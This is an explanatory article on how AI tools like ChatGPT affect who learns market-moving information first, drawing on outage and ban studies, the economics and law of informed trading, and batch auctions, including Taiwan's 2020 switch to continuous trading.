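| Slower group hears after 6.4 hours | 2.08 hours | 6.4 hours | 5.4 hours | 6.4 |

The ratio can make a change look larger than it is. In the second row, the ratio rises tenfold, but the head start grows by only 54 minutes.

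The best measure depends on what people do with the information. With a warning about contaminated food, nobody is harmed when someone else hears sooner, so the average delay and the slower group's delay matter most. But if ten flats go to the first applicants, the faster group may take them all within five hours. The slower group then gains nothing from hearing after 6.4 hours instead of 10, so the useful measure is the share of each group that hears in time.

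A common problem in research on social networks is choosing a few people to tell first so that a message reaches as many others as possible. This approach can still leave out poorly connected people, so Benjamin Fish and colleagues proposed in 2019 to choose whom to tell first in a way that raises the chance of the message reaching the person least likely to hear it.

Researchers can rarely see when each investor learned something, so to measure the effect of AI, several have studied how trading changed when people suddenly lost access to ChatGPT.

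### When ChatGPT went offline

An unexpected outage of a generative AI tool works like an experiment because its timing is unrelated to company news. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, found that trading volume in US shares fell significantly during outages. They used eight outages in trading hours between February and August 2023, lasting from 18 minutes to four hours, according to Chong, in *Generative AI and the stock market*. Volume fell by about 10% of its average level.

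Trading began to fall about 30 minutes into an outage rather than immediately, so investors were probably using ChatGPT for research and not to place orders. The fall was larger for companies that had just published news. Each trade also moved prices less during outages, which suggests that fewer well-informed people were trading.

*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) examines small investors' trading during 21 ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024. It compares trading in each share during each five-minute interval of an outage with trading in the same share at the same time of day on the previous five trading days. During outages, small investors' trading volume fell by 5.6% and their number of trades by 6.3%.

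Share prices also moved together less during ChatGPT outages, when a single common factor explained 11.4% of the variation in five-minute returns across the market, compared with 17.0% at normal times. He concludes that ChatGPT leads small investors to similar opinions, and that some of their trading is overreaction. When ChatGPT was available and small investors were mostly selling a share, its price fell for several minutes but rose over the following days. These investors may have read the news sooner without understanding it better. He had no records of individual accounts, so he cannot show whether the investors who overreacted were using ChatGPT.

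On 31 March 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for users in Italy after the country's data protection authority ruled against the service, and it restored access on 28 April. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared financial analysts based in Italy with analysts elsewhere who covered the same Italian companies, using a sample of 177 analysts and 112 companies. During the ban, the likelihood that analysts in Italy would issue a forecast fell by 10.9% relative to that of analysts elsewhere. The published version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), also reports that forecasts became less accurate and that detection software found less AI-written text in Italian analysts' reports.

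During Italy's ChatGPT ban, spreads on Italian shares widened by about one and a half standard deviations relative to similar European shares. That is a very large change for a month without one new tool, so other events in Italy may have contributed. The increase was smaller for companies with more institutional shareholders, which fits the idea that small investors depended more on ChatGPT. Some Italians could still reach ChatGPT through foreign servers, which would make the measured effects smaller than those of losing access completely.

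### Why did spreads move in opposite directions?

Spreads widened during Italy's ban on ChatGPT, but a study by He found that they narrowed by 2.5% during ChatGPT outages in the US. Both results can be right if losing ChatGPT for hours affects spreads differently from losing it for weeks.

In the earlier example, a market maker needed a half-spread of 2 cents to break even because one trade in five came from customers who knew about a 10-cent price change. When ChatGPT goes down for two hours, some people who would have used it to read the news stop trading. If informed trades fall from 20% to 19% of the total, the break-even half-spread falls to 1.9 cents.

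Over a month, analysts without ChatGPT also publish less, so more of each company's news comes as a surprise. If the typical price change grows to 12 cents, half the spread rises to 2.4 cents. Bertomeu and colleagues found some support for this second effect in Italian shares, which reacted more strongly to earnings announcements during the ban. On this reading, AI gives its users a head start in the short run but spreads information more widely over time. However, the two studies covered different countries and kinds of investor, which alone could explain the difference.

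### Who gains more, small investors or professionals?

Transcripts of company earnings calls average about 7,000 words, and professional investors had software to analyse such documents long before ChatGPT. *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (Koziatek, 2025) describes a study by Anne Chang, Xi Dong, Xiumin Martin and Changyun Zhou, who used ChatGPT to rate the tone of years of earnings calls and checked whose trades matched the ratings. Before ChatGPT's release, the trades of short sellers, who are mostly professionals betting on price falls, matched the ratings, while small investors' trades did not. Small investors' trades began to match the ratings soon after the release, but this match almost vanished during ChatGPT outages.

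*AI (ChatGPT) Democratization and Trading Inequality* (Martin, 2025) reports that short sellers' trades matched the ratings less closely after the release. The gap between the two groups therefore narrowed from both sides. But trades can match an AI's reading and still come after the price has moved, and professionals may have switched to better tools.

Two other studies suggest that AI narrows the gap. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* reports that small investors' trading profits improved relative to those of institutions. It also reports that prices became more efficient after ChatGPT's launch, but that the gains peaked about 10.5 months later. It attributes this to more people using the same models and therefore making the same mistakes. UB School of Management's *When AI reads the fine print, markets begin to shift* reports that informed trading and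 trading costs fell after ChatGPT's release, mostly at companies with complex filings that AI explains well.

Evidence from Cheng, Lin and Zhao suggests that AI may widen the gap. During the ChatGPT outages they studied, trading fell more among institutions than among small investors, which suggests that institutions were making more use of ChatGPT. Lin told Chong that institutions may also benefit more from automated, real-time processing because they have the staff and systems to set it up. For example, a fund can connect a model to every new filing, while a small investor might paste one report into a chat window.

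Skill also affects how much people gain from the same tool. LeCompte's *Usefulness of AI Chatbots to Individual Investors* summarises experiments by Alex Kim and colleagues in which people forecast companies' earnings from call transcripts or from AI summaries written for their level of knowledge. The summaries improved accuracy by 18% for the more knowledgeable participants and by 7% for the others.

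AI also seems to work best on companies where small investors have less need of it. *The Promise and Peril of Generative AI* (2024) found that GPT's earnings forecasts were more accurate for companies that many analysts already follow. An investor could gain a head start of hours or days on a company that few people follow, but the model is less reliable there. People who cannot tell when a model is unreliable could lose money by acting quickly on its output.

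What small investors learn from AI-written posts may depend on where they read them. Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance*, used detection software to find such posts on two investment sites, Seeking Alpha and Reddit's WallStreetBets. Seeking Alpha charges for subscriptions and its editors review every article, while anyone can post on WallStreetBets without review.

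On Seeking Alpha, writers used AI more when they covered an unfamiliar company. Very positive AI-written articles preceded an average gain of 0.35% in the share price over the next week, with no later reversal. On WallStreetBets, AI use rose after small investors had been buying heavily. Extreme short-term price jumps of the kind that attract gamblers were 44% more likely in the week after AI-written posts. The study does not show that AI caused either pattern. But Seeking Alpha had the more useful articles, and its readers are richer, with an average household income of $321,000. AI could therefore help well-off investors catch up with professionals while poorer ones fall further behind.

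### When access to agents becomes a question of distribution

These studies mostly concern chatbots that answer questions. Agents that watch for news and act on it could produce larger differences, because their owners do not have to be at a screen. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of difference between people, which are whether they have an agent, how good it is, and how many they can run. Quality includes speed and access to live data as well as reasoning.

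People with more agents can find information sooner because agents can divide up a search, just as many copies of a model can divide up a day's company reports. If a family's only agent needs five hours to check 600 websites for new flats, a property company with 100 identical agents needs three minutes. The company could then contact most landlords hours before the family does.

Sharp and colleagues argue that agents differ from earlier tools such as spreadsheets because an agent does a task itself instead of helping a person do it, and may compete directly against somebody else's agent. Their argument draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who held that justice depends partly on how a society distributes things that are useful whatever a person's aims, such as income. If agents become that broadly useful, their distribution becomes a matter of justice too, and not just of consumer choice.

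Agents would not necessarily increase inequality. A free agent that finds benefits a family is entitled to and fills in the forms would help people who cannot pay an adviser. Falling costs could also give almost everyone an agent that is good enough for ordinary tasks. That would help a great deal with a food warning, but less with the ten flats, where the family still loses if the company's agents arrive first. Sharp and colleagues wrote before agents were widely used and do not measure the size of any of these gaps.

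### Paid plans, live data and restricted models

AI companies' more expensive plans often provide stronger reasoning or faster responses, which Sharp and colleagues call "pay-to-perform." In December 2024, OpenAI introduced a ChatGPT plan at $200 a month, ten times the price of its ordinary paid plan. That comes to $2,400 a year, which is 24% of a $10,000 portfolio but only 0.024% of a $10 million one. A small investor would need an implausibly large improvement in returns to justify the subscription.

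Some of these services directly affect when people learn things. Hirshleifer and colleagues mention ChatGPT Pulse, which OpenAI launched in September 2025 to prepare daily briefings from a user's chats and calendar. At launch, only subscribers on the $200 plan could use it. A daily briefing could alert someone to a grant or a job vacancy before they would have thought to look, though it is far too slow for trading on breaking news.

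Access to live information can matter more than the choice of model. In October 2025, Anthropic let financial firms connect its Claude models to live market data from the London Stock Exchange Group and real-time transcripts of earnings calls from Aiera. Someone who uses the same model without such a feed may have to wait until the news reaches a public website. If that takes ten minutes, a model that reads twice as fast will not make up for the delay.

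AI companies also let some customers use new models before others. In March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, Morgan Stanley said it was the only wealth-management firm with early access to OpenAI's new products. The bank used the model to help its advisers search its own research. Early access to a model can help a customer read public news faster, but it doesn't give them the news any earlier. The advantage lasts until competitors get a model of similar quality.

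### Does the AI company learn first?

An assistant receives information from its users as well as giving it to them. If thousands of people in one region ask how to return the same faulty car part, the company that runs the assistant could notice the problem before the carmaker's investors do.

Kuhle (2024), in *Information Aggregation in Markets with Analysts, Experts, and Chatbots*, models a financial market in which traders interpret public news differently and ask a chatbot for free advice. The chatbot's operator learns about the asset from their questions. Prices become more informative, which helps everyone, but the operator ends up better informed than any other participant. This theoretical prediction depends on the operator being able and willing to analyse the questions, which privacy rules or the company's own policy could prevent.

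The assistant may also get little information from its users beyond their mood. CUHK Business School describes research on investors' questions to an AI service, in which the answers mostly echoed existing market sentiment. Repeating what other investors already think does not help anyone learn the facts sooner.

### Whose knowledge does an AI pass on?

An AI that learns from people's opinions also affects whose knowledge reaches everyone else. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models this effect. The model helps explain why something a small group notices early may have little influence on what everyone else believes, though it does not measure who hears first.

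In the model, everyone wants to estimate the same number, such as how many days a new illness lasts. Each person starts with one private estimate, equally reliable as everyone else's, and gets no further evidence. In each round, people replace their estimate with a weighted average of the estimates around them, until everyone agrees. The best answer is the simple average of the original estimates, so Acemoglu and colleagues judge the final answer by its distance from that average.

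Suppose a population consists of one group of 80 people and another of 20. Two people from the same group are four times as likely to be in contact as two from different groups. Members of the larger group then give 94% of their attention to one another, while members of the smaller group divide theirs equally between the two groups. The smaller group holds 20% of the original information, but its estimates get only 11% of the weight in the final answer.

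Now an AI joins in and, in each round, mixes a weighted average of people's current estimates with its own previous answer. People then give the AI's answer some weight in their next estimates. The table applies the paper's formula to the example, assuming that everyone gives the AI's answer half the weight and that the AI mixes the average and its previous answer equally.

| Larger group's share of the AI's training weight | Larger group's weight in the final answer | Smaller group's weight |
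|---|---|---|
| No AI | 89% | 11% |
| 95% | 93% | 7% |
| 80% | 83% | 17% |
| 50% | 64% | 36% |
| Best possible answer | 80% | 20% |

An AI that learns from each group in proportion to the group's size brings the answer closer to the best one. If the larger group writes nearly everything the AI learns from, the smaller group's knowledge counts for even less than it did without AI. Giving both groups equal weight overcorrects and leaves the answer further from the best one than it was without AI.

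A designer seldom knows exactly how separate the groups are or who relies on the AI, so Acemoglu and colleagues ask whether any choice of training weights would improve the answer across a range of situations. A range of weights does if the AI updates slowly enough, but essentially none do if it updates too quickly, because the AI then keeps learning from opinions it has already influenced.

Suppose the AI learns from the groups in proportion to their size, but members of the smaller group give it 95% of their attention and members of the larger group give it only 1%. By the same formula, an AI that replaces 90% of its answer each round raises the larger group's weight from 89.5% to 90.1%. An AI that replaces only 10% lowers that weight to 86.2%. The slower AI keeps more of people's original estimates, from before they influenced one another.

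This result does not imply that an assistant should be slow to report breaking news, because nothing new happens in the model after the first round and fast updating therefore cannot deliver fresh facts. The proof also assumes groups that are much more separate than those in the example. With groups of 80 and 20, contact within a group is always more than eight times as likely as contact between groups, and at the top of the range it is more than 80 times as likely. Acemoglu and colleagues chose these limits to simplify the proof, so the result may also hold for less divided groups.

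They also compare one general AI with separate AIs for separate topics. One might learn about a local illness from the people who live with it, and another about factory jobs from factory workers. The separate AIs improve the answer on both topics, while replacing them with a single AI makes the answer worse on at least one. But this comparison assumes the designer knows which group is informed about each topic, and that each group relies more than the other on the AI for its own topic. It also treats people who know nothing about a topic as if they had estimated zero. A real assistant could leave those people out of the average, which would remove some of the advantage of separate AIs.

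## Is profit from a head start unfair, wasteful or useful?

Profit from a head start is useful when it pays for information that nobody would otherwise have found, and mostly wasteful when it rewards being first with news that everyone is about to get. Whether it is fair is a separate question. Under most theories of fairness, it is unfair to trade on a stolen press release and fair to use an AI agent that reads a public filing quickly, but the theories differ on paid feeds and faster cables.

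### Why somebody has to profit from information

*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) explains why prices cannot reflect all available information when information costs money. Suppose it costs $1,000 to study a company, and the share price already reflects whatever the study would reveal. An investor can then save $1,000 by looking at the price instead. If everyone does so, nobody studies the company and the price stops reflecting what a study would reveal, which makes studying the company profitable again.

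In their model, traders can pay to learn part of a risky asset's future return, while the rest is unpredictable. Those who don't pay try to work out from the price what the others know. They can only do so roughly, because a high price may mean good news or just a shortage of the asset. Traders keep buying the information until it no longer makes them better off than watching the price. As long as some traders buy it and others do not, this happens when

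*U* / *I* = e^(2*ac*).

Here *U* is the uncertainty about the return, measured as variance, for traders who see only the price, and *I* is the uncertainty for traders who bought the information. The information costs *c*, and *a* measures how much traders dislike risk. If *a* × *c* is 0.1, traders who see only the price face 22% more uncertainty than those who bought the information. If the cost doubles, the gap grows to 49%. In this model, anything that makes information cheaper, such as an AI agent that reads contracts for a few cents, therefore makes prices more informative.

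Profit from a head start is useful when it rewards finding information that the market might otherwise miss. An analyst might spend three weeks on a parts maker's contracts and find a clause that lets its main customer leave next year. If the analyst could not profit from this, perhaps nobody would read the clause, and the share price would stay too high until the customer left. The market gains much less when a firm pays to react 5 microseconds sooner to a price change in Chicago, because a rival would otherwise make the same trade 5 microseconds later. Somebody has to earn enough to make watching the news worthwhile, but the market does not need to reward being 5 microseconds faster.

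### When knowing sooner helps nobody else

Grossman and Stiglitz did not try to show how much information is best for society. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, had already compared what information is worth to one person with what it is worth to everyone. Hirshleifer distinguishes foreknowledge from discovery. Foreknowledge is learning early what will become obvious anyway, such as tomorrow's weather. Discovery is finding something that would stay hidden unless somebody looked, such as the properties of a new alloy.

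In a weather version of Hirshleifer's example, each person will have 200 units of corn next year if the weather is good and 80 if it is bad. A claim to one unit of next year's corn if the weather is good trades for 0.3 units of today's corn, and a claim to one unit if it is bad trades for 0.5.

One person secretly learns that the weather will be good and sells 80 bad-weather claims, which will be worthless, for 40 units of today's corn. That buys 133 good-weather claims, so the person ends up with 333 units next year instead of 200. The extra 133 units come from the neighbours. If everyone had heard the forecast before trading, nobody would have bought the worthless claims and everyone would have had 200 units. The forecast lets one person profit but gives the community no extra corn, so any resources people spend on getting it first are wasted.

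A forecast becomes useful to the community if people can do more than trade on it. Suppose each person can give up one unit of corn today to grow 2.5 more next year, but has to choose between a crop for good weather and a crop for bad weather. A public forecast lets everyone plant the right one. A secret forecast doesn't help even the person who has it plant the right crop, because market prices don't yet reflect it. At those prices, the bad-weather crop is worth 1.25 units of today's corn and the good-weather crop only 0.75. Someone who knows that good weather is coming therefore still plants the bad-weather crop and sells the claims to it to somebody who doesn't know.

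The clause in the parts maker's contract would also have become known eventually. But if the share price falls a year early, a bank can reconsider a loan and the managers can look for another customer, while a lead of 5 microseconds is too short for anyone to use in this way.

Fox, Glosten and Rauterberg (2018), in *Informed Trading and Its Regulation*, develop a similar test for all trading on better information. They ask how strongly the profit encourages people to produce new information, and how much sooner the trading brings that information into the price. They conclude that trading on research is good for society, but that trading on announcements that machines read within moments is bad for it. Companies decide on investments and takeovers over months, so a price that adjusts moments sooner barely helps them. Such fast trading also uses skilled people and equipment that could do something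 else, and it widens spreads, which makes it more expensive for researchers to trade on what they find.

Research can also attract too much money. Hirshleifer imagines a horse race that costs $100 to run, although knowing which horse is fastest is worth only $5 to society. An owner who expects to win $90 in bets would not pay the full cost, but several owners who are each sure of their own horse might share it. Similarly, ten funds might each pay an analyst to read the same contract. Fox and colleagues admit that their favourable view of research involves some speculation.

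Some fast trading is useful. *Fairness in Financial Markets* (Angel and McCabe, 2010) gives the example of a fund that trades at $100.00 while the shares it holds cost only $99.90. Traders sell the fund and buy the shares until the gap nearly closes, so small investors no longer overpay for the fund. This is a good reason to want such traders in the market, but small investors would hardly notice if all these traders were a thousandth of a second slower.

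### Who bears the loss?

Fox and colleagues use an example to show where an informed trader's profit comes from. A researcher concludes that a $60 share is worth $70, and buys 10,000 shares a day for 100 days at an average of $65.05. When the research becomes public, the researcher has gained almost $5 million. Market makers lose the same amount because they sold a million more shares than they bought.

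The researcher's buying pushes up the price, which costs other buyers exactly as much as it gives other sellers, so other investors break even as a group. Corgill describes a more common view in the *Indiana Law Journal*, that the losers are investors who would have traded differently had they known the news. But someone who sells shares to pay for a new roof would have sold them anyway, and gets a higher price because the researcher is buying.

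In a race for a stale quote, the direct loser is usually a market maker, but it can be a pension fund that has left an order waiting in the book. Market makers pass their losses on through wider spreads. At the rate measured in London in 2015, the races would cost a pension fund that trades £1 billion of shares a year about £53,000 a year.

Fox and colleagues argue that even this cost ends up with somebody else, because investors who expect to pay more whenever they trade will offer less for a share. If a share changes hands once a year, each sale costs an extra cent and investors want a 5% return, the share is worth about 20 cents less. The company's founders and early investors lose that money when they first sell shares to the public, while the lower price compensates later buyers for the wider spread. This works only if investors foresee the cost. If races become more expensive after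 a pension fund has bought its shares, the fund bears the loss.

From this, Fox and colleagues conclude that efficiency matters more than fairness. By similar reasoning, they find that trading by company insiders is not unfair either, although they consider most of it harmful. That second conclusion suggests their argument overlooks how a profit was made, which can matter as well as who paid for it. Shoplifting, for example, is wrong even if the shop breaks even by raising its prices and its customers barely notice.

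### What makes an advantage unfair?

**Equal access.** In 1963, the mining company Texas Gulf Sulphur found a rich body of ore in Canada, and insiders bought its shares before the public heard about it. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against them in *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur Co.* (1968). According to the SEC Historical Society's *Fair To All People*, the court held that investors on impersonal exchanges should have "relatively equal access to material information". Insiders also had to wait until the news had spread, and the court found that one director had ordered shares too soon, after the company told reporters but before the main financial ticker carried the story.

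A practical argument for equal access is that people will invest less if they expect insiders to keep profiting at their expense, as The Concise Encyclopedia of Economics explains. But a rule requiring everyone to have the same information would also stop the analyst from profiting from weeks of reading, and Fox and colleagues doubt that supporters of equal information want this. Bainbridge (2018), in *Equal Access to Information*, objects that the court misrepresented the precedents it relied on. This objection weakens the ruling as law but does not show that the principle is wrong.

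In 1979, the law professor Victor Brudney proposed a narrower test, under which an advantage is unfair if other investors cannot lawfully overcome it, no matter how much they work or spend. By this test, an advantage gained from the minutes of a private board meeting is unfair because outsiders cannot lawfully read them, but one gained by studying a published contract is not, because anyone may do the same.

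**Breach of duty.** Vincent Chiarella worked for a printer that prepared takeover documents. The customers hid the names of the companies they planned to buy, but Chiarella worked them out from other details and bought shares in those companies. He made just over $30,000 in 14 months. In *Chiarella v. United States* (1980), a Supreme Court majority overturned his conviction and rejected the equal-access theory. It held that silence is fraud only if a trader has a duty to speak, and that Chiarella had no such duty to the strangers who sold him their shares.

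The court followed the same approach in *Dirks v. SEC* (1983). A former officer of an insurance group told Raymond Dirks, an analyst, about a huge fraud there. Dirks investigated and told clients, who sold their shares. Because the former officer wanted to expose the fraud rather than gain from it, the court found that the officer had breached no duty and that Dirks had not broken the law by passing on the information. This approach has the advantage of leaving analysts free to ask awkward questions.

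The misappropriation theory, which the Supreme Court accepted in *O'Hagan*, would also cover a printer's employee who betrays a customer's trust, but it leaves gaps. According to *Insider Information and the Limits of Insider Trading* (Yadav, 2018), someone who comes across confidential papers and owes no duty to their owner may trade on them. Hackers usually owe no such duty either. In 2009, an appeals court ruled that a hacker who lied about their identity to get into a computer could still be liable for securities fraud, but it left open whether exploiting a weakness in the software would count as deception. Hacking may be a crime in either case, but the investor on the other side of the trade loses just as much whichever method the hacker used.

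**Better prices.** In 1966, the law professor Henry Manne argued that insider trading was not unfair and should be legal. In his view, insiders' trades bring accurate information into prices sooner, and the profits reward managers for creating value. Shareholders may lose money on some trades with insiders, but they gain from more accurate prices.

Fishman and Hagerty (1992) showed that insider trading can make prices less accurate, because outsiders have less reason to do research if an insider will trade first. Fox and colleagues add that companies would soon have announced most inside information anyway, so insider trading makes prices accurate only slightly earlier.

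*Insider Trading and Market Structure* (Yadav, 2016) compares company insiders with high-frequency traders, whose head start is lawful. These traders, whom the paper calls "structural insiders," keep their computers in the exchange's building, buy its direct data feeds and react automatically. In the paper's example, an investor in Montana understands a company well but sends an order based on outdated prices. The fast traders see the order's effect on the market before others do and take a small part of the investor's gain.

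Yadav argues that this does some of the same harm as insider trading. Both put everyone else at a lasting disadvantage and make research less rewarding, yet the law forbids only insider trading. Yadav wants lawmakers to explain why they treat the two so differently, but does not call for a ban on high-frequency trading and acknowledges that it can narrow spreads and help prices adjust faster. Part of the answer is the size of the advantage. An insider who knows about a takeover may gain 30% on a single trade, while the winner of a typical London race gained about half of the smallest possible price change.

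**Fair procedures and fair outcomes.** Angel and McCabe find high-frequency trading procedurally fair because the same rules apply to everyone and exchanges sell anyone space for their computers at published prices. They judge outcomes by how traders use their speed. For example, traders help other investors by keeping a fund's price in line with its holdings, and harm them by tricking them with false orders.

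Angel and McCabe also apply a checklist by the finance researchers Hersh Shefrin and Meir Statman. Fast trading passes most of its tests but does less well on equal information and equal power to process it. They reply that microseconds matter only to rival fast traders, and that Warren Buffett also has an advantage over most investors. The later London data weaken the first reply, because slower firms had posted most of the quotes that fast traders took. The comparison with Buffett is also incomplete, because a skilled investor may discover something new, while a faster machine reacts to what others already know.

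### Four cases compared

The following table applies each view to four cases. The verdicts follow from the views, but their authors did not judge these exact cases.

| View | Stolen press release | Paid feed of public news | Faster cable | AI agent that reads a public filing in two seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal access | Unfair | Unfair if the public has to wait | Doubtful | Fair |
| Brudney's test | Unfair | Fair if anyone may buy it | Fair | Fair |
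| Breach of duty | Unfair if the thief deceived or betrayed someone | Fair unless the seller owes the public equal treatment | Fair | Fair |
| Manne's better prices | Faster prices, but no reward for creating value | Slightly faster prices | Almost no benefit | Depends on what it finds |
| Yadav's lawful insiders | Ordinary securities fraud | Similar harm to insider trading | Similar harm to insider trading | Similar only if it also gets the filing first |
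| Angel and McCabe's fair procedure | Unfair | Fair if sold to all on the same terms | Fair | Fair |

Trading on the stolen press release is the hardest case to defend. It may correct the price half an hour early, but the profit goes to somebody who neither discovered anything nor helped the company, so Manne's argument about rewarding managers does not apply.

Verdicts differ most on the paid feed, partly because they depend on who is selling it. The fee itself is not a waste in Hirshleifer's sense, since it only moves money from a trader to the seller. It may be useful if it pays for a survey that would not otherwise exist. Fox and colleagues accept trading on an outside institution's information when the institution agrees, because this encourages it to produce more information. That is a better argument for selling early access to a university's survey than for selling faster delivery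 of a president's posts, which the president would write anyway.

The faster cable is the clearest waste of the four, even though it is fair by most of the tests. A firm spends money on land, equipment and engineers mainly to take trades from a rival. That waste is a stronger argument for ending such spending than a claim that the firm cheated.

The usefulness of the AI agent's head start depends less on the two seconds it needs to read the filing than on how long anyone else would take to find the same thing. If a dozen other programs will pick out the same profit figure a second later, the agent's gain is no more useful than the cable owner's. But if it notices a clause on page 180 that nobody else would have spotted for six months, it has done the same kind of work as the analyst.

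The fairness of a head start depends partly on who owns the agent. Under the Texas Gulf Sulphur ruling, a director could not use an agent to trade the moment the company's filing appeared, because insiders have to give news time to spread. An outsider with no early knowledge of the filing would not have to wait.

### Do consent, effort or open sale make it fair?

Market makers arguably consent to losing some races, because they know that faster traders exist, choose to post prices anyway and charge a spread to cover the risk. Pension savers don't make this choice themselves, but their fund's managers make it for them. The managers' consent means more if they can trade elsewhere, and Yadav reports that some have moved orders to venues that advertise little or no high-frequency trading. The victims of a stolen press release cannot have consented, because they did not know about the theft.

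Effort does not always justify profiting from a head start. Chief Justice Warren Burger's dissent in *Chiarella* would have let traders profit from superior experience, foresight or hard work, but not from unlawful means. Chiarella's detective work took some ingenuity, but breaking into a newswire does too. Building a faster cable is lawful and takes a great deal of effort, but Hirshleifer would count that effort as waste. Hard work best supports a claim to profit when it produces information that others did not have.

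Angel and McCabe's main defence is that anyone may buy the same speed. Yadav replies that only specialists with large resources can afford it, so the choice is mostly theoretical. A feed costing $100,000 a month, for example, would take 12% of a $10 million fund's assets each year. Brudney's test would still allow the advantage, because the obstacle is money rather than law. But small investors can benefit without buying speed themselves if a fund or broker buys it for them and competition makes it pass on the gains.

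If a two-second lead were priced low enough for every investor to buy it, nobody would be ahead. A seller therefore has a reason to charge enough to keep the number of customers small. Open sale can be a fair way to allocate the lead, because every investor has the same right to bid, but those who don't buy it still get the information later. The complaint is stronger if the seller holds back the free version of an announcement, because customers then pay to avoid a delay that the seller chose to impose.

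## Which market designs take away the reward for speed?

Batch auctions can make a lead of a few microseconds almost worthless, but they do little to reduce the value of a two-second lead, which an AI agent might gain by reading faster. Exchanges that sell faster access also have little reason to hold batch auctions. Other designs delay incoming orders, sell priority to the highest bidder or mark down bids from traders who are close to the market. None of these designs prevents someone who saw the news before publication from profiting from it.

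### How a batch auction works

An ordinary exchange handles orders one at a time, so whoever arrives first gets the stale quote. Budish and colleagues proposed that exchanges instead hold a batch auction, for example every tenth of a second. Each auction has four steps:

1. Traders send, change and withdraw orders, which nobody else can see yet.
2. When the interval ends, the exchange adds up how many shares people would buy and sell at each price.
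3. It chooses the price at which the most shares can change hands, and everyone who trades does so at that price.
4. It publishes the result and the unfilled orders, and the next interval begins.

Suppose buyers want 300 shares at up to $100.02 and 200 more at up to $100.01. Sellers offer 200 shares at $100.00 or more and another 200 at $100.02 or more. At $100.02, 300 shares can be sold, compared with 200 at $100.01, so every trade happens at $100.02. Orders that arrive in the same interval at the same price rank equally, whichever came first.

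Suppose a market maker has offered 500 shares at $100.02, and news raises their value to $100.10. The market maker usually has time to withdraw the offer before the auction. If the news comes so late that only two fast traders can react, each bids for the 500 shares. A bid of $100.05 loses to one of $100.06, so both have a reason to bid almost $100.10. Their bids raise the auction price, so the market maker loses very little. In a continuous market, the faster of the two would have paid $100.02 and kept the difference.

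This protection depends on competition. If only one trader knows the news when the auction takes place, that trader still buys at $100.02.

### How long a lead survives

Suppose one firm can react to news instantly and its rival needs 50 microseconds. In a continuous market, the faster firm wins every time. With an auction every 100 milliseconds, it has an advantage only if the news arrives in the last 50 microseconds before an auction, which is 0.05% of the time, because otherwise both firms get their orders in.

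*The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions* (Budish, 2023) explains that the share of news for which a lead matters generally equals the lead divided by the interval between auctions. If the news is a price from the same market, the share is zero, because new prices appear only after an auction and everyone then has nearly a full interval to respond.

Budish gives the example of Spread Networks, which in 2010 invested $300 million in a fibre-optic cable between New York and Chicago. The cable cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13, giving its users a lead of about 1.5 milliseconds each way. With auctions every 100 milliseconds, that lead would matter for only 1.5% of news, and traders using the cable would still have to outbid one another.

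The following table applies the same division to longer leads and intervals.

| Lead | Auction every 0.1 seconds | Auction every second | Auction every 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 microseconds | 0.05% of news | 0.005% | 0.001% |
| 50 milliseconds | 50% | 5% | 1% |
| 2 seconds | 100%, lasting 20 auctions | 100%, lasting 2 auctions | 40% |
| 4 minutes | 100%, lasting 2,400 auctions | 100%, lasting 240 auctions | 100%, lasting 48 auctions |

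If a market holds an auction every tenth of a second, an AI agent that understands a court ruling in three seconds can trade in about twenty auctions before a rival that needs five seconds. During those two seconds, it can buy from anyone who has not yet understood the ruling, almost as it could in a continuous market.

Batch auctions would limit profits more if several agents read at nearly the same speed. If two agents finish reading 40 milliseconds apart, they reach the same auction 60% of the time and have to compete on price. Agents built on the same model may often be this close, so their owners would gain less from making them a few milliseconds faster. But an agent that is seconds ahead of the others would keep its advantage.

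A longer interval could protect slower readers too. If auctions were 200 seconds apart, a two-second lead would matter for only 1% of news, but an order arriving at a random moment would wait 100 seconds on average. Few people would accept that delay in ordinary trading. But many exchanges start the day with an auction, which gives people all night to read the previous evening's news, although anyone who can trade after hours can act before the auction.

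### What happened when Taiwan gave up batch auctions

The Taiwan Stock Exchange was the only large exchange that mainly used batch auctions until 23 March 2020, when it replaced auctions held every five seconds with continuous trading. Taipei Times (2020) reported that the exchange expected the change to make trading more efficient and give traders more information before they traded.

*On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compared the 100 largest Taiwanese companies with similar companies in South Korea, where trading rules had not changed. It measured how far prices moved against market makers in the 15 seconds after a trade. After adjusting for changes in Korea, this loss rose by 36.4% from its earlier level. The theory of races for stale quotes predicts such a rise.

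Market makers' other costs and profits fell by 10.9%, possibly because they no longer had to hold unwanted shares until the next auction. This offset part of the increase, so the cost of trading rose by 5.1%, or about $11 for someone who buys and later sells $100,000 of shares. Costs rose for heavily traded shares but hardly changed for the least traded companies in the sample. Trading volume increased, but measures of how quickly prices reflected information gave mixed results.

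The pandemic began to disrupt markets around the time of the switch, so Indriawan and colleagues compared November 2019 to January 2020 with May to July 2020. They got similar results when they included the months in between. Taiwan and South Korea also responded to the pandemic in similar ways. This makes the comparison more convincing, but the evidence still comes from a single event.

Continuous trading seems to have worked better for smaller companies. Aldridge reports that a 2026 study by Lee, Riccò and Wang found that trading conditions and price accuracy improved for small and medium-sized Taiwanese companies after the switch. But faster traders gained more, and individual investors in smaller companies lost more. These results are compatible with those of Indriawan and colleagues, who studied only the largest companies.

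Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reports more favourable results, with narrower spreads and more than twice as many shares on offer. Indriawan and colleagues found wider spreads and slightly fewer shares on offer. Citadel Securities is a high-frequency market maker with a commercial interest in continuous trading. The results may also differ partly because of how spreads and shares on offer were measured, since an auction has no continuously posted prices to compare with those of an ordinary order book.

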